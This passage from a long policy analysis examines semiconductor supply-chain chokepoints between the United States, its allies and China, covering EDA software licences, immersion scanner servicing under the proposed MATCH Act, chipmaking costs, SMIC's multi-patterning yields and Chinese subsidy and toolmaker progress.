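| Lithography machines | Skills that blueprints do not convey; precision lenses | Partial; none in EUV |
| Microchips | Years of engineering experience; imported equipment | Partial |
| EDA software | Too few users to supply feedback | Partial |
| Photoresists | Secret formulas; missing raw materials | Not named separately |
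| Microspheres | Impure domestic raw materials | Domestic substitute |
| Precision polishing | Unknown composition of foreign polishing discs | Still dominated by foreign suppliers |

Several of these obstacles are forms of tacit know-how, which is slow to acquire even with generous funding. Li Guojie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told the newspaper that China could not close the gap in chips "just by throwing money at it".

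The articles put at least as much weight on customers. CSET found that Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often bought foreign components because they did not trust domestic suppliers. One oil company said it would not dare use a Chinese underwater connector, because a failure would cost far more than the part. Promising university research also frequently failed to become a product. In some industries, foreign suppliers could add to these problems by cutting their prices. The newspaper blamed them for a 90 percent fall in the price of one display material, which left more than 20 Chinese producers with heavy losses.

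A research subsidy does little about any of this. Li favoured government purchases of Chinese chips, arguing that a product nobody uses cannot improve. Beijing has since moved in that direction. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (Van Gerven, 2026) cites reports that chipmakers must now buy at least half of their new production equipment from domestic suppliers. The state's first chip fund gave little to toolmakers, but its third has made equipment a priority, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*.

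Export controls can have some of the same effect as a purchasing rule, but perhaps only if they last. Xia Gang, chief engineer at a Chinese information security institute, told the newspaper that customers would respond to a short ban on EDA software by finding pirated copies and waiting for it to end, but that a ban lasting decades would force China to develop its own. If Xia was right, suppliers can stop selling for a while without losing a chokepoint, as long as buyers expect sales to resume.

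It is hard to say how far China has escaped these chokepoints since 2018. Zhang's introduction says China has broken foreign monopolies in 60 to 70 percent of the 35 areas, but the translated article gives the same figure for areas with "meaningful breakthroughs or partial progress", which is a much weaker claim. The article cites no sources for most of its judgements, though some have outside support. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* also found that Chinese companies had become leaders in lidar, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, and that China still relied heavily on foreign companies for commercial aircraft and cutting-edge semiconductors.

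Which problems were solved is more informative than the percentage solved. The article lists lidar, battery separators and bearing steel as successes, and places most of the unsolved problems in chipmaking equipment, medicine and precision instruments. This is roughly what the criteria predict, since chipmaking tools score high on cost, tacit know-how and supplier concentration. But foreign governments have also restricted chipmaking equipment far more than battery parts, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the difficulty of the item and how much to the controls.

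### The price of self-sufficiency

The chip industry says no country could afford to escape every chokepoint at once. The Semiconductor Industry Association, drawing on a report it wrote with the Boston Consulting Group, estimated that fully self-sufficient supply chains would need at least $1 trillion in additional upfront investment and would raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. The $1 trillion is the total for every major region to build its own supply chain, large enough to meet its consumption at the time, though people sometimes quote it as the cost for one country.

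The association has an interest in this conclusion. Its members buy and sell worldwide, and it used the same document to ask Washington for manufacturing subsidies and an end to broad unilateral export restrictions. The sum is also less daunting than in 2021. The Commission's proposal cites a forecast that world chip sales will pass $1 trillion in 2026, so the investment would equal about one year's sales, though construction costs have risen too.

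The number of separate inputs may be a bigger obstacle than the total cost. The association counted more than 50 types of equipment, as many as 300 materials, and more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region held over 65 percent of the market. A country that wants to be free of leverage has to deal with all of these, but it can gain leverage from a single input that its rival cannot replace. ASML, for example, gives the Netherlands a strong position even though Europe makes less than 10 percent of the world's semiconductors.

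But few governments aim for complete self-sufficiency. The usual reply to the industry's estimate is that a state can concentrate on the inputs that an unfriendly supplier might plausibly withhold, and stockpile or do without the rest. Market share is a poor guide for deciding which inputs to concentrate on.

China's effort to make ballpoint pen tips shows how a government can choose the wrong item to subsidise. The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese industry, recounts that the science ministry started a research project in 2011 because China imported the tiny steel balls that release the ink. After five years and 60 million yuan of state money, a state-owned steelmaker succeeded. But the new tips did not work well with the Swiss machines and the Japanese and German inks that pen makers already used, and the whole market was too small to justify a production line. China reportedly still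 imports 80 percent of its ballpoints. It had subsidised an item that had few suppliers, but no foreign government was likely to withhold it, and going without it would have done little harm.

Gallium is a better target for subsidies in countries that depend on China. Khan judged that the world could produce several times as much gallium as it does, and that producers outside China were probably limiting output because of a surplus. A government could remove much of the danger of depending on China fairly cheaply by paying for some refining capacity. The plant would give it little leverage over other countries, since they could build one too.

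### Leverage over friends

A country that becomes indispensable to its rivals usually becomes indispensable to its allies too. In 2019, for example, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea during a political dispute. The United States has similar power over Taiwan through its toolmakers, as the Huawei rule showed. Khan suggested that the United States could threaten to impose such rules to win allies' cooperation on chip controls.

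The Commission's proposal lists Europe's reliance on the United States, as well as Asia, among the dependencies that expose it to "coercive pressure". From this point of view, Europe should support ASML partly so that it has something to withhold if Washington threatens to cut off chips or software.

Defenders of indispensability reply that mutual dependence makes everyone more careful. If the Netherlands needs American components to build scanners and the United States needs the scanners to make chips, neither gains much from cutting the other off. This is plausible for governments that expect to keep working together. It is less reassuring for a country like South Korea in 2019, which depended on one supplier for a material it needed every week.

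Allies could instead subsidise rivals to one another's companies. A second maker of EUV scanners, in the United States or Japan, would protect chipmakers if the Dutch government refused to supply them. Two governments instead of one would also have to refuse sales to China to keep the scanners out of its hands.

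## Tangibility, and the machines already delivered

Governments can generally withhold machines more easily than files, as the ban on EUV scanners suggests. Chip-design software is a partial exception because its users depend on the seller long after they install it. Immersion DUV scanners are another, because suppliers delivered hundreds of them to China while the sales were legal, and those machines still work.

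### Software that the seller has to renew

Chinese customers already have copies of EDA software when a ban begins, but several things still tie them to the seller.

EDA companies usually rent out their programs for about three years at a time. Each program checks for a key that works only on particular computers and expires on a set date. A skilled programmer can disable this check, though a large company that did so would risk lawsuits wherever it sells its chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security made clear that its controls on a program also cover the keys that unlock or renew it.

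The vendor also will not fix a bug that a designer finds in a pirated copy. An undetected error can ruin a set of photomasks costing millions of dollars and delay a chip by months.

The strongest tie between chip designers and current design software is the fab's process design kit. The fab writes each kit for particular design programs and certifies the versions that give correct results. It accepts a layout only after the designer has checked it with a certified version. A Chinese designer with a five-year-old copy of the software would therefore struggle to use TSMC's newest process.

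This tie is weaker if the designer uses a Chinese fab. SMIC writes its own kits and can write them for whatever software its customers have. It also moves to new nodes slowly because it cannot buy EUV scanners, so old software probably stays useful longer. The controls on machines may have made the controls on software less effective.

Huawei is a similar case. American EDA companies stopped supporting it in 2019, but it has since designed the phone processors and Ascend chips that SMIC makes. In March 2023 Huawei announced that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei that year, so Huawei's engineers presumably used older American programs, unannounced Chinese ones, or both to design them.

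The United States briefly tried a much broader software ban in 2025. In late May the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed a licence to sell EDA software to customers in China, even for designing ordinary chips. Until then it had mainly restricted sales to particular buyers and for particular uses, along with software for gate-all-around transistors, which leading fabs use at 2 nm. The three companies had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, and Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services. But China had restricted rare-earth exports in April, and the two governments were bargaining over both sets of controls. The department withdrew the requirement on 2 July as part of a trade deal.

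The restrictions disrupted business, but six weeks was too short to test the chokepoint because most customers' keys had not expired. In September Synopsys partly blamed the restrictions for weak sales of its ready-made circuit blocks, since Chinese customers had started fewer new designs. In October President Trump threatened controls on all "critical software", then dropped the threat after another truce.

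Chinese EDA companies gain customers from this uncertainty, but in 2025 their products still had large gaps. Empyrean, the biggest, offered a complete set of programs for designing analogue chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound, but not for the most advanced digital chips. In October 2025 a company linked to the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier released programs for drawing schematics and laying out circuit boards, which are much easier tasks than laying out billions of transistors for a 5 nm process.

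### How soon a cutoff hurts

How quickly a cutoff of a physical input affects a fab depends mostly on how often the fab has to buy that input again. A fab can keep using a scanner it already has, but it must keep buying photoresist and spare parts. It also needs services such as repair, calibration and software updates. The timings below are rough and assume the fab has only ordinary reserves.

| Input | When a cutoff starts to hurt | What the buyer can still do |
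|---|---|---|
| Scanners | When the fab next expands or a machine wears out | Keep running the machines it has |
| Photomasks | With the next new chip design | Keep making existing designs |
| Photoresist | Within months | Very little once supplies run out or spoil |
| Spare parts | Within weeks to about a year, depending on the part | Strip idle machines or buy copies |
| Repair and calibration | Gradually, over months | Hire the engineers who used to do the work |
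| EDA software | When keys expire or a fab introduces a new process | Use old or pirated copies |

Photoresist is the clearest example of an item whose cutoff would take effect quickly. It usually keeps for less than a year, so a fab cannot protect itself with a five-year stockpile. Switching brands is also difficult because engineers adjust exposure, baking and etching to suit one formula, and they have to run test wafers again if it changes. This is why Japan's 2019 controls on photoresist sales to South Korea caused such alarm.

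Cutting off photoresist has a fast effect, but it may not last, because Chinese chemical companies may learn to make a good enough version. Goods that buyers must keep restocking are best suited to bargaining, because the supplier can resume deliveries as soon as it gets what it wants. Withholding scanners does little at first, but the effect grows as the buyer tries to expand and the technology advances.

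Photomasks are harder to classify. A set lasts for many thousands of wafers, so a ban on masks would not affect chips already in production, and SMIC makes many of its own. To stop SMIC from producing new designs, governments would have to withhold either the machines that write masks or the blank plates, which come mainly from Japan. Mask-writing machines already in China would keep working after a ban, as scanners would. Each new mask uses up a plate, so a ban on plates would take effect sooner.

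Services are the least tangible input. A repair may need only a phone call or a software update, which customs officers will not see. But a government can still enforce a servicing ban, because it can fine the company that employs the engineers, and the company knows which customers it is helping. The ban can therefore affect scanners that have already been exported.

### China's immersion scanners

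@lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, estimates that China has 350 immersion scanners in operation, worth more than $25 billion. The pseudonymous engineer claims 30 years of experience in chip lithography and publishes on a website called LithoWar. The estimate is informal, because ASML does not publish a count by country, but it is believable. It works out to about $71 million per scanner, close to ASML's average price. ASML sold 254 immersion scanners worldwide in 2023 and 2024 combined. China bought about a third of ASML's machines by value in those years and could not buy EUV machines, so it probably bought at least a hundred of the immersion scanners.

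Advanced chips need only a small part of this fleet. ASML rates one common model at 275 wafers an hour. Suppose it averages half that over a month, allowing for maintenance and waiting:

275 × 24 × 30 × 0.5 = about 99,000 exposures a month

Suppose too that each 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. One scanner could then process about 2,500 wafers a month, and 20 scanners could support a fab making 50,000. These figures are illustrative, but even if the fab needed three times as many scanners, that would be less than a fifth of the fleet. The rest print memory and older kinds of chip, which need fewer immersion exposures per wafer.

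Blocking new scanner sales would therefore do little to China's current output of AI chips. If scanners on the advanced lines failed, the government could order other fabs to give up machines or parts. This would be easier than building a scanner, but still slow and expensive, because models differ, moving a scanner normally requires the maker's engineers, and fabs match machines carefully so that one layer lines up with the next.

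The number of installed machines is also growing. Zhang reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese fabs to support demand for equipment in 2027 and beyond. If Congress debates a ban for months, those fabs will have time to order before it takes effect.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would cover both new and old scanners. House members introduced it on 2 April 2026, and senators introduced their own version the same month.

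The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), in the draft prepared for introduction, tells officials to identify "chokepoints" every year. A machine or component qualifies if no "country of concern", a group that includes China and Russia, produces it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This is close to asking whether China can replace it. The draft also lists several types of machine that officials must include whatever their performance:

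- All immersion DUV scanners.
- Tools for making the vertical connections through a chip, which high-bandwidth memory needs.
- Cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures.
- Tools for depositing cobalt.

Officials would have to deny licences to export or service these machines anywhere in China, except in existing fabs that foreign companies own and operate. If some of the 350 scanners are in such fabs, the servicing ban would affect fewer than 350.

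A wider ban would cut off Chinese toolmakers, every Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, and five named chipmakers from almost any item that American export law can reach. The Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* lists the five as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Read literally, the ban could include spare parts and photoresist, so the draft would stop ongoing supplies as well as equipment and services.

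The definition of servicing is also broad. It covers installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance, whether in person or remote, so an ASML engineer could not legally explain a fault over the phone.

Allied governments would get 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one extension of up to 90 days. After that, the United States would impose its own controls on exports from any ally that had not complied. The draft would extend US jurisdiction to foreign machines containing any controlled American parts, or a chip presumed to come from American technology. That probably covers every modern scanner.

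The draft law would lapse after five years, so it would be less permanent than ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* suggests. The fixed end date could weaken the law's effect if Chinese fabs thought they could keep their machines running until then.

By 16 April, lawmakers had scaled back the bill but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners, according to Freifeld of Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that they removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools.

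Accounts of the House and Senate versions conflict. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found them identical in substance, though the Senate version puts more emphasis on incentives for allies. @lithos_graphein attributes the servicing ban only to the Senate version. The House draft originally contained the ban, so if the House version later lacked it, lawmakers must have removed it.

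The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill on 22 April (TrendForce, *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, 2026), while the Senate version stayed in committee. In July, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text includes a softer version of the MATCH Act. They cite Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said the act would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote.

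The servicing ban seems to have survived in some form. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that the text presses allies to stop maintaining tools at Chinese fabs. This is weaker than imposing the ban on allies, which matters because the Dutch government opposes the act. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington that day to lobby against it, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

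### What a servicing ban might do

The case for a servicing ban starts with how much maintenance these machines need. ChinaTalk describes it as constant, with ASML and Tokyo Electron keeping full-time staff at fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts told the newsletter that all the tools would stop working within a year without this help. If they are right, a servicing ban would work much faster than a ban on new machines, which might not have the same effect even in a decade.

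Supporters also think the current rules are unfair because the United States stops Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing machines at advanced Chinese fabs, while the Netherlands and Japan let their companies continue. Servicing machines in China can bring in as much as a quarter of a company's income, according to ChinaTalk. The act's Senate sponsors want to close the gap between these rules, and Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says it would let American firms compete on equal terms.

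The American withdrawal is also the closest thing to a test of the one-year prediction. American engineers stopped supporting advanced Chinese fabs after the October 2022 controls. Those fabs rely heavily on American etching, deposition and inspection tools, yet four years later they are still producing chips, and SMIC now makes the processors in Huawei's newest AI chips. The prediction looks much too strong for these kinds of tools. It may still hold for scanners, which are more complicated and which ASML has kept servicing.

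China already has many of the people it would need. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers locally, and much of the industry uses subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects these engineers to stay behind and do the same work for higher pay. But certain specialised repairs require experts from abroad, so some faults would probably take longer to repair or never be repaired.

Parts may be a bigger problem than people. A DUV scanner's light source is an excimer laser, which eventually wears out and needs replacing. The usual suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk considers it unclear whether the act would stop them from delivering lasers to Chinese fabs. The House draft looks clearer, since it restricts almost all items, including components, going to the named chipmakers. But officials would have to enforce it, and ChinaTalk expects the administration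 to do no more than the minimum. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, also thinks the White House would have considerable discretion.

Chinese suppliers could provide replacements for some of the parts. Beijing RSLaser makes light sources, and unauthorised companies sell copies of other components made from leaked designs. A copy may wear out sooner or hold the machine's settings less precisely, which would mean more downtime and more ruined wafers. A fab might accept these losses if it is making scarce AI chips for a government that badly wants them.

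The effect would also vary by machine. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, so a fab that could not maintain its Tokyo Electron machines could buy Chinese ones instead. It has no such alternative for immersion scanners, and their failure could, in the newsletter's view, end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

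A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce output and raise costs but not stop production quickly. The drop in output would depend on how many spare parts Chinese fabs have stockpiled and how much ASML's local engineers know about the hardest repairs, neither of which outsiders can easily observe.

### The LithoWar argument

The most unusual objection to the ban comes from @lithos_graphein, who wants to slow China's chip industry but thinks the MATCH Act would give it the one thing it lacks. The author is pseudonymous, so outsiders cannot check their career or interests, and nobody has tested the prediction.

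Nikon makes immersion scanners that @lithos_graphein considers as good as ASML's, but it cannot get them into advanced fabs. On this view, good technology is not enough because the established supplier controls the specification that a fab builds its process around. Continuing to sell China some immersion scanners would keep ASML as the established supplier and keep any Chinese rival out. The chips that China makes on them would meanwhile become obsolete, so the United States would have no need to hurry.

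If ASML had to stop servicing its scanners in China, Chinese fabs would need another company to do it. @lithos_graphein expects this to be Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker. While servicing the scanners, it could take them apart and study each component. More importantly, it could collect their operating data, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the fabs cannot see today. With this data, the argument goes, a Chinese company could learn to build the banned scanners itself, and export controls on them would no longer matter.

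Parts of this are plausible. Other critics of the controls, including ASML's finance chief, have argued that cutting off sales creates customers for Chinese toolmakers. A servicing contract would give a new company practice on hundreds of working machines. ASML's presence also discourages fabs from tampering with their scanners, since a fab that damaged one might lose both the machine and ASML's help, but fabs would have much less to lose after a ban.

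The claim that this data would lead to a finished scanner is less convincing. A Chinese company can already buy or borrow an immersion scanner and dismantle it. It needs only one, so the other 349 add little to what it can learn from the parts. Machine data would show how a scanner drifts, overheats and corrects itself, but not how to polish the lenses or manufacture the laser. The data may also be hard to read without ASML's software, and ASML might be able to remove some of it or lock it before leaving.

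Nikon's failure doesn't show that selling scanners to China will keep a Chinese rival out forever, because Nikon has to persuade fabs that are free to choose ASML. The Chinese government can order a fab to try a domestic scanner, and can pay for the wafers the scanner ruins, even if ASML is still selling. It has already used this kind of pressure for other chipmaking tools.

Both sides' predictions depend on how well Chinese engineers could maintain the fleet without ASML. If they could do it easily, the ban would achieve little, and Aishengna would have working machines to learn from. If they could not, China would lose production, but Aishengna would also have fewer working machines to study. The worst outcome for supporters of the ban is in between, where the scanners run so badly that Chinese fabs are desperate for a replacement, but still work well enough for engineers to learn how to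 build one.

Governments could instead stop new sales and let ASML continue servicing the old machines. ASML would still hold the fleet's data, and governments could still threaten to cut off servicing later. But China's advanced production lines would keep running, and the threat would weaken as Chinese engineers and parts makers prepared for it.

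## Cost, and what subsidies have bought

If foreign suppliers stop selling and servicing their machines, China's obvious response is to spend more money. How far that helps depends on what kind of cost the chokepoint rests on. In the endnote where Khan lists the criteria, this one is the single word "expensive", which could refer to three quite different things:

- The price of the item, such as what a fab pays ASML for a scanner.
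- The cost of developing a rival, which another company would have to pay before it could sell a comparable scanner.
- The penalty for doing without the item, which is the extra cost of making chips with older tools or computing on older chips.

An item's price does little to make it a robust chokepoint, because a rich buyer can pay it. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Price also stops mattering once the supplier refuses to sell. A high price may even weaken a chokepoint, because large profits attract rivals.

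The development cost affects how soon a buyer can find another source, and the penalty determines how much the buyer loses until then. But a severe penalty also gives the buyer more reason to fund a rival supplier.

### Current prices

ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners in 2025 for €11.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, or about €240 million each. A few were "High-NA" machines, which have larger optics and print finer features. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts those at about €350 million and ordinary EUV scanners at €170–200 million. The range for ordinary scanners looks out of date. ASML had delivered only about ten High-NA machines in total, and even if it had counted all ten in its 2025 revenue, the other 38 scanners would have averaged more than €210 million. ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript* attributes the year's growth in EUV revenue partly to significantly higher prices.

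Immersion scanners cost about a third as much. ASML (2026) reported 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, including €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines. The other €24.5 billion came from new and used systems. Zacks, an investment research firm, attributes 42 percent of system sales to immersion scanners, which works out to about €78 million for each of the 131 that ASML shipped.

| Item | Approximate price |
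|---|---|
| High-NA EUV scanner | €350 million |
| Average EUV scanner sold in 2025 | €240 million |
| Average immersion scanner sold in 2025 | €78 million |
| Cheaper chipmaking machines | $5–10 million |
| New fab | $10–20 billion |

Equipment accounts for 70–80 percent of the cost of a new fab, according to IAPS. A government that subsidises a fab is therefore mostly paying for machines, and the toolmakers' home countries receive much of the money.

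### Why there is room for so few suppliers

ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, about 14 percent of its sales. A newcomer that sold five EUV scanners a year at ASML's average price would take in €1.2 billion. A research budget a quarter the size of ASML's would use up all of that, leaving nothing to pay for building the scanners. The newcomer would probably also have to offer a discount to get anyone to try an unproven scanner.

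Chipmakers face the same problem. Khan wrote in 2021 that the world market could support only a handful of leading fabs. GlobalFoundries, then the largest contract chipmaker with fabs in the United States, announced in 2018 that it would stop developing processes beyond 12 nm. It had customers and experience, but each new generation of chips cost more and only a few buyers needed it.

Yet cost only partly explains ASML's monopoly. If EUV scanners earn the company's overall gross margin of 52.8 percent, the average scanner brings in about €128 million in gross profit, so 47 scanners would cover the €6 billion ASML spent bringing EUV to market. ASML now sells that many in a year. Several large companies could afford to spend €6 billion for a share of such a market, but they would have to wait many years without knowing whether their machine would work, and they would still lack ASML's experience.

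The market is growing quickly as well. ASML's sales reached €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028, but customers kept raising their forecasts. A larger market leaves more room for a second supplier, and chipmakers waiting for scanners have a reason to welcome one. But ASML made €5 billion in profit that quarter, which it can use to stay ahead.

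### The penalty for using older chips

Khan's estimates of the cost of using older chips are easier to understand as a budget. The study behind them, CSET's *AI Chips*, noted in 2020 that training a leading AI system could cost $100 million. The table shows what the same work would cost if a developer had to use the best chips still available to it.

| Chips withheld | Cost of the same work | Work that $100 million still buys |
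|---|---|---|
| 28 nm and below | $1.3 billion | 8 percent |
| 16 nm and below | $500 million | 20 percent |
| 5 nm and below | Less than $200 million | More than half |

A government could easily find an extra $400 million for one important system, but supporting a whole industry on these terms would be harder. If a country's developers needed $10 billion worth of computing on 5 nm chips each year, the 16 nm limit would add $40 billion to their annual costs, and the 5 nm limit would add less than $10 billion.

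Much of the penalty is for electricity, because older transistors use more power for the same calculation. In CSET's model, a fab charged $233 for a 7 nm chip and $238 for an equivalent 5 nm chip, so the difference in total cost between them came almost entirely from running the chips. Cheap and plentiful electricity reduces this part of the penalty, and Patel and colleagues think China has no trouble supplying its data centres with power.

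Since Khan wrote, leading chip designers have moved to 3 nm and are starting to use 2 nm, so a buyer limited to 7 nm is about three generations behind instead of one. Nobody seems to have recalculated Khan's table for the new nodes.

A comparison by Epoch AI gives a rough idea of how quickly the gap can grow. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 for 5.5 times the price, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. The P100 is a 16 nm chip and the GB300 belongs to the 5 nm family, but Khan's penalty for roughly that difference in node is only 5 times. Most of the remaining gain comes from better chip design. A country cut off from new nodes can still improve its designs, so 37 times would overstate its disadvantage, although Epoch's figure leaves out electricity.

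### Making advanced chips without EUV

Khan's calculation of these multiples also assumes that an efficient fab makes the older chips. China has to make its 7 nm chips without EUV scanners, which raises their cost further.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). STEEL is a laboratory that takes chips apart for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It compared Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3, with a phone processor made on TSMC's older N6 process. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre and N6 about 108 million, so SMIC's process is slightly denser than one for which TSMC uses EUV.

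SMIC does this by printing coarse lines and multiplying them. For the fins of its transistors, it appears to print guide lines 128 nm apart, coat their sides with a thin film, and then remove the guide lines, which leaves two lines for each original. It then repeats the process to get four, spaced 32 nm apart. SMIC also uses this quadruple patterning for its finest wires, whereas TSMC needs only double patterning on N6. Each round adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and increases the risk of misplacing a line.

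Nobody outside SMIC knows exactly what this costs. The most widely quoted figures are in TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025), which relays a report that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that its yield is a third of TSMC's. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If both figures are right, then:

Cost per working chip = wafer cost ÷ working chips per wafer = 1.5 ÷ ⅓ = 4.5 times TSMC's

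But the figures seem to come from an earlier Financial Times report. According to Evertiq, an electronics news site, the newspaper reported that SMIC would *charge* 50 percent more for 5 nm and 7 nm products, and that its 7 nm yield could be less than a third of TSMC's. The 7 nm yield estimate has apparently been misapplied to 5 nm. SMIC has also had time to improve since then, so 4.5 times is only a rough guide to how large the penalty can be.

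Newer evidence suggests that yield was still a problem in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified SMIC's N+3 process in the Kirin 9030 that December. According to a news story about the analysis, quoted in a forum post by jsheard (2025) in *Chinese foundry SMIC achieves 5nm production without EUV tools*, the processor was probably being made at a loss, with many dies thrown away or sold as lesser chips. EnkiAI's *SMIC's AI Chip Strategy 2026* gives a yield of 20 to 40 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910C, but this is a poor guide to SMIC's yield because TSMC made many of the processor dies in those chips.

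A single yield figure can also mislead, because yield depends on the size of the chip. A common approximation is:

Yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Suppose, for illustration, that SMIC has 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre and TSMC has 0.1. For a chip of 140 square millimetres, about the size of the Kirin 9030, SMIC's yield would be 50 percent and TSMC's 87 percent. For a 600-square-millimetre AI die, SMIC's would fall to 5 percent and TSMC's to 55 percent. Chipmakers salvage many large dies by switching off the damaged parts, and designers can use several small dies instead of one big one. Still, a defect rate that is tolerable for phone chips may be ruinous for large AI processors.

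The penalty will probably increase as SMIC moves to more advanced processes. STEEL Team and colleagues think its next process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm chips, which went on sale in 2020. But SMIC would need quadruple patterning on more layers, and they expect this step to take longer and cost more than the last one.

### What China has spent

China's subsidies are large but hard to add up. The main programme is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which takes stakes in companies. Local governments and state banks also provide money.

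| Date | Support | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| From 2014 | First subsidies from the Big Fund, as broken down by Khan | $12.7 billion |
| 2018 | Sum the state was reportedly raising for the fund's second phase | Up to $31.5 billion |
| 2021 | Khan's figure for all chip subsidies | $15 billion a year |
| 2023 | State funding for Huawei, according to Patel and colleagues | $30 billion |
| From 2024 | Expected investment by the fund's third phase | More than $47 billion |

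Adding the rows would overstate the total, because the amounts overlap and an investment fund may get some of its money back. The amounts are still very large compared with toolmakers' research spending. The third phase alone could pay for more than eight years of ASML's research at the 2025 rate.

IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* notes that the Big Fund has suffered from corruption and waste, and doubts that leading Chinese chip companies can effectively absorb much more funding. Some of the state's money has also gone abroad. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei, SMIC and CXMT to buy more than half of their foreign equipment in 2024 from American companies.

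### Where Chinese toolmakers have gained

The second phase of the Big Fund put much more money into equipment than the first did. CSET has since measured how Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales changed from 2019 to 2024, using revenue that companies reported to TechInsights.

| Type of tool | Chinese share in 2024 | Gain since 2019, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dry stripping (removes photoresist) | 35 percent | 17 |
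| Dry etching | 11 percent | 9 |
| Physical vapour deposition | 10 percent | 9 |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 7 percent | 6 |
| Atomic layer deposition | Less than 1 percent | None |

Chinese companies also gained eight percentage points of the market for machines that polish wafers flat, almost entirely through Hwatsing, a firm that grew out of research Tsinghua University began in 2000. China had 1.5 percent of this market in 2022 and almost 11 percent a year later. The jump followed the October 2022 controls, so it may have come as much from fabs looking for Chinese suppliers as from two decades of public support.

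The biggest gain in the table, in dry stripping tools, is less impressive than it looks because China acquired much of its position instead of developing it. The leading seller, Mattson, is an American-based company that a Chinese state investor bought in 2016. The market is also small, worth about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching.

Chinese toolmakers sell little abroad, so their world market shares understate what they have achieved at home. Tom's Hardware reports that they now routinely approach or exceed parity with foreign firms in cleaning, etching, deposition and heat treatment, mostly for mature processes. IAPS is more sceptical and thinks China has matched foreign capabilities only in simpler work such as packaging and testing. CSET's figures for deposition help explain the difference. Chinese companies have done well in the older methods but have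 sold almost no atomic layer deposition tools, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time and are essential at advanced nodes. They are further along in etching, and 5 nm production lines reportedly use etching tools from the Chinese company AMEC, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026).

Chinese competition is beginning to affect foreign toolmakers. Combined sales to China by Japan's five largest toolmakers fell by 10 percent in the year to March 2026, their first fall, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). But some of the fall was likely after the earlier stockpiling, even without new Chinese rivals.

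Progress has been slower in metrology (measurement) and inspection. CSET lists six groups of equipment in which Chinese firms gained world market share, and neither this group nor lithography is among them. Quadruple patterning makes the weakness in inspection more serious because it adds etching and deposition steps. China can increasingly supply the tools for these steps itself, but each step also creates errors that the fab has to find. If the fab finds them late, it wastes more work on wafers that are already ruined.

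James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reported in August that China's toolmakers "now outsell KLA in etch and deposition", but this is not evidence that a Chinese fab could replace its KLA machines. KLA, the leading inspection company, mainly sells inspection tools, so outselling it in etching and deposition, where other companies lead, would be a minor achievement. James may instead be comparing Chinese sales of etching and deposition tools with KLA's total sales. That would show that Chinese toolmakers have become big businesses, which is true. Analysts' forecasts in China Daily put the 2025 revenue of Naura, the largest, at around $7 billion.

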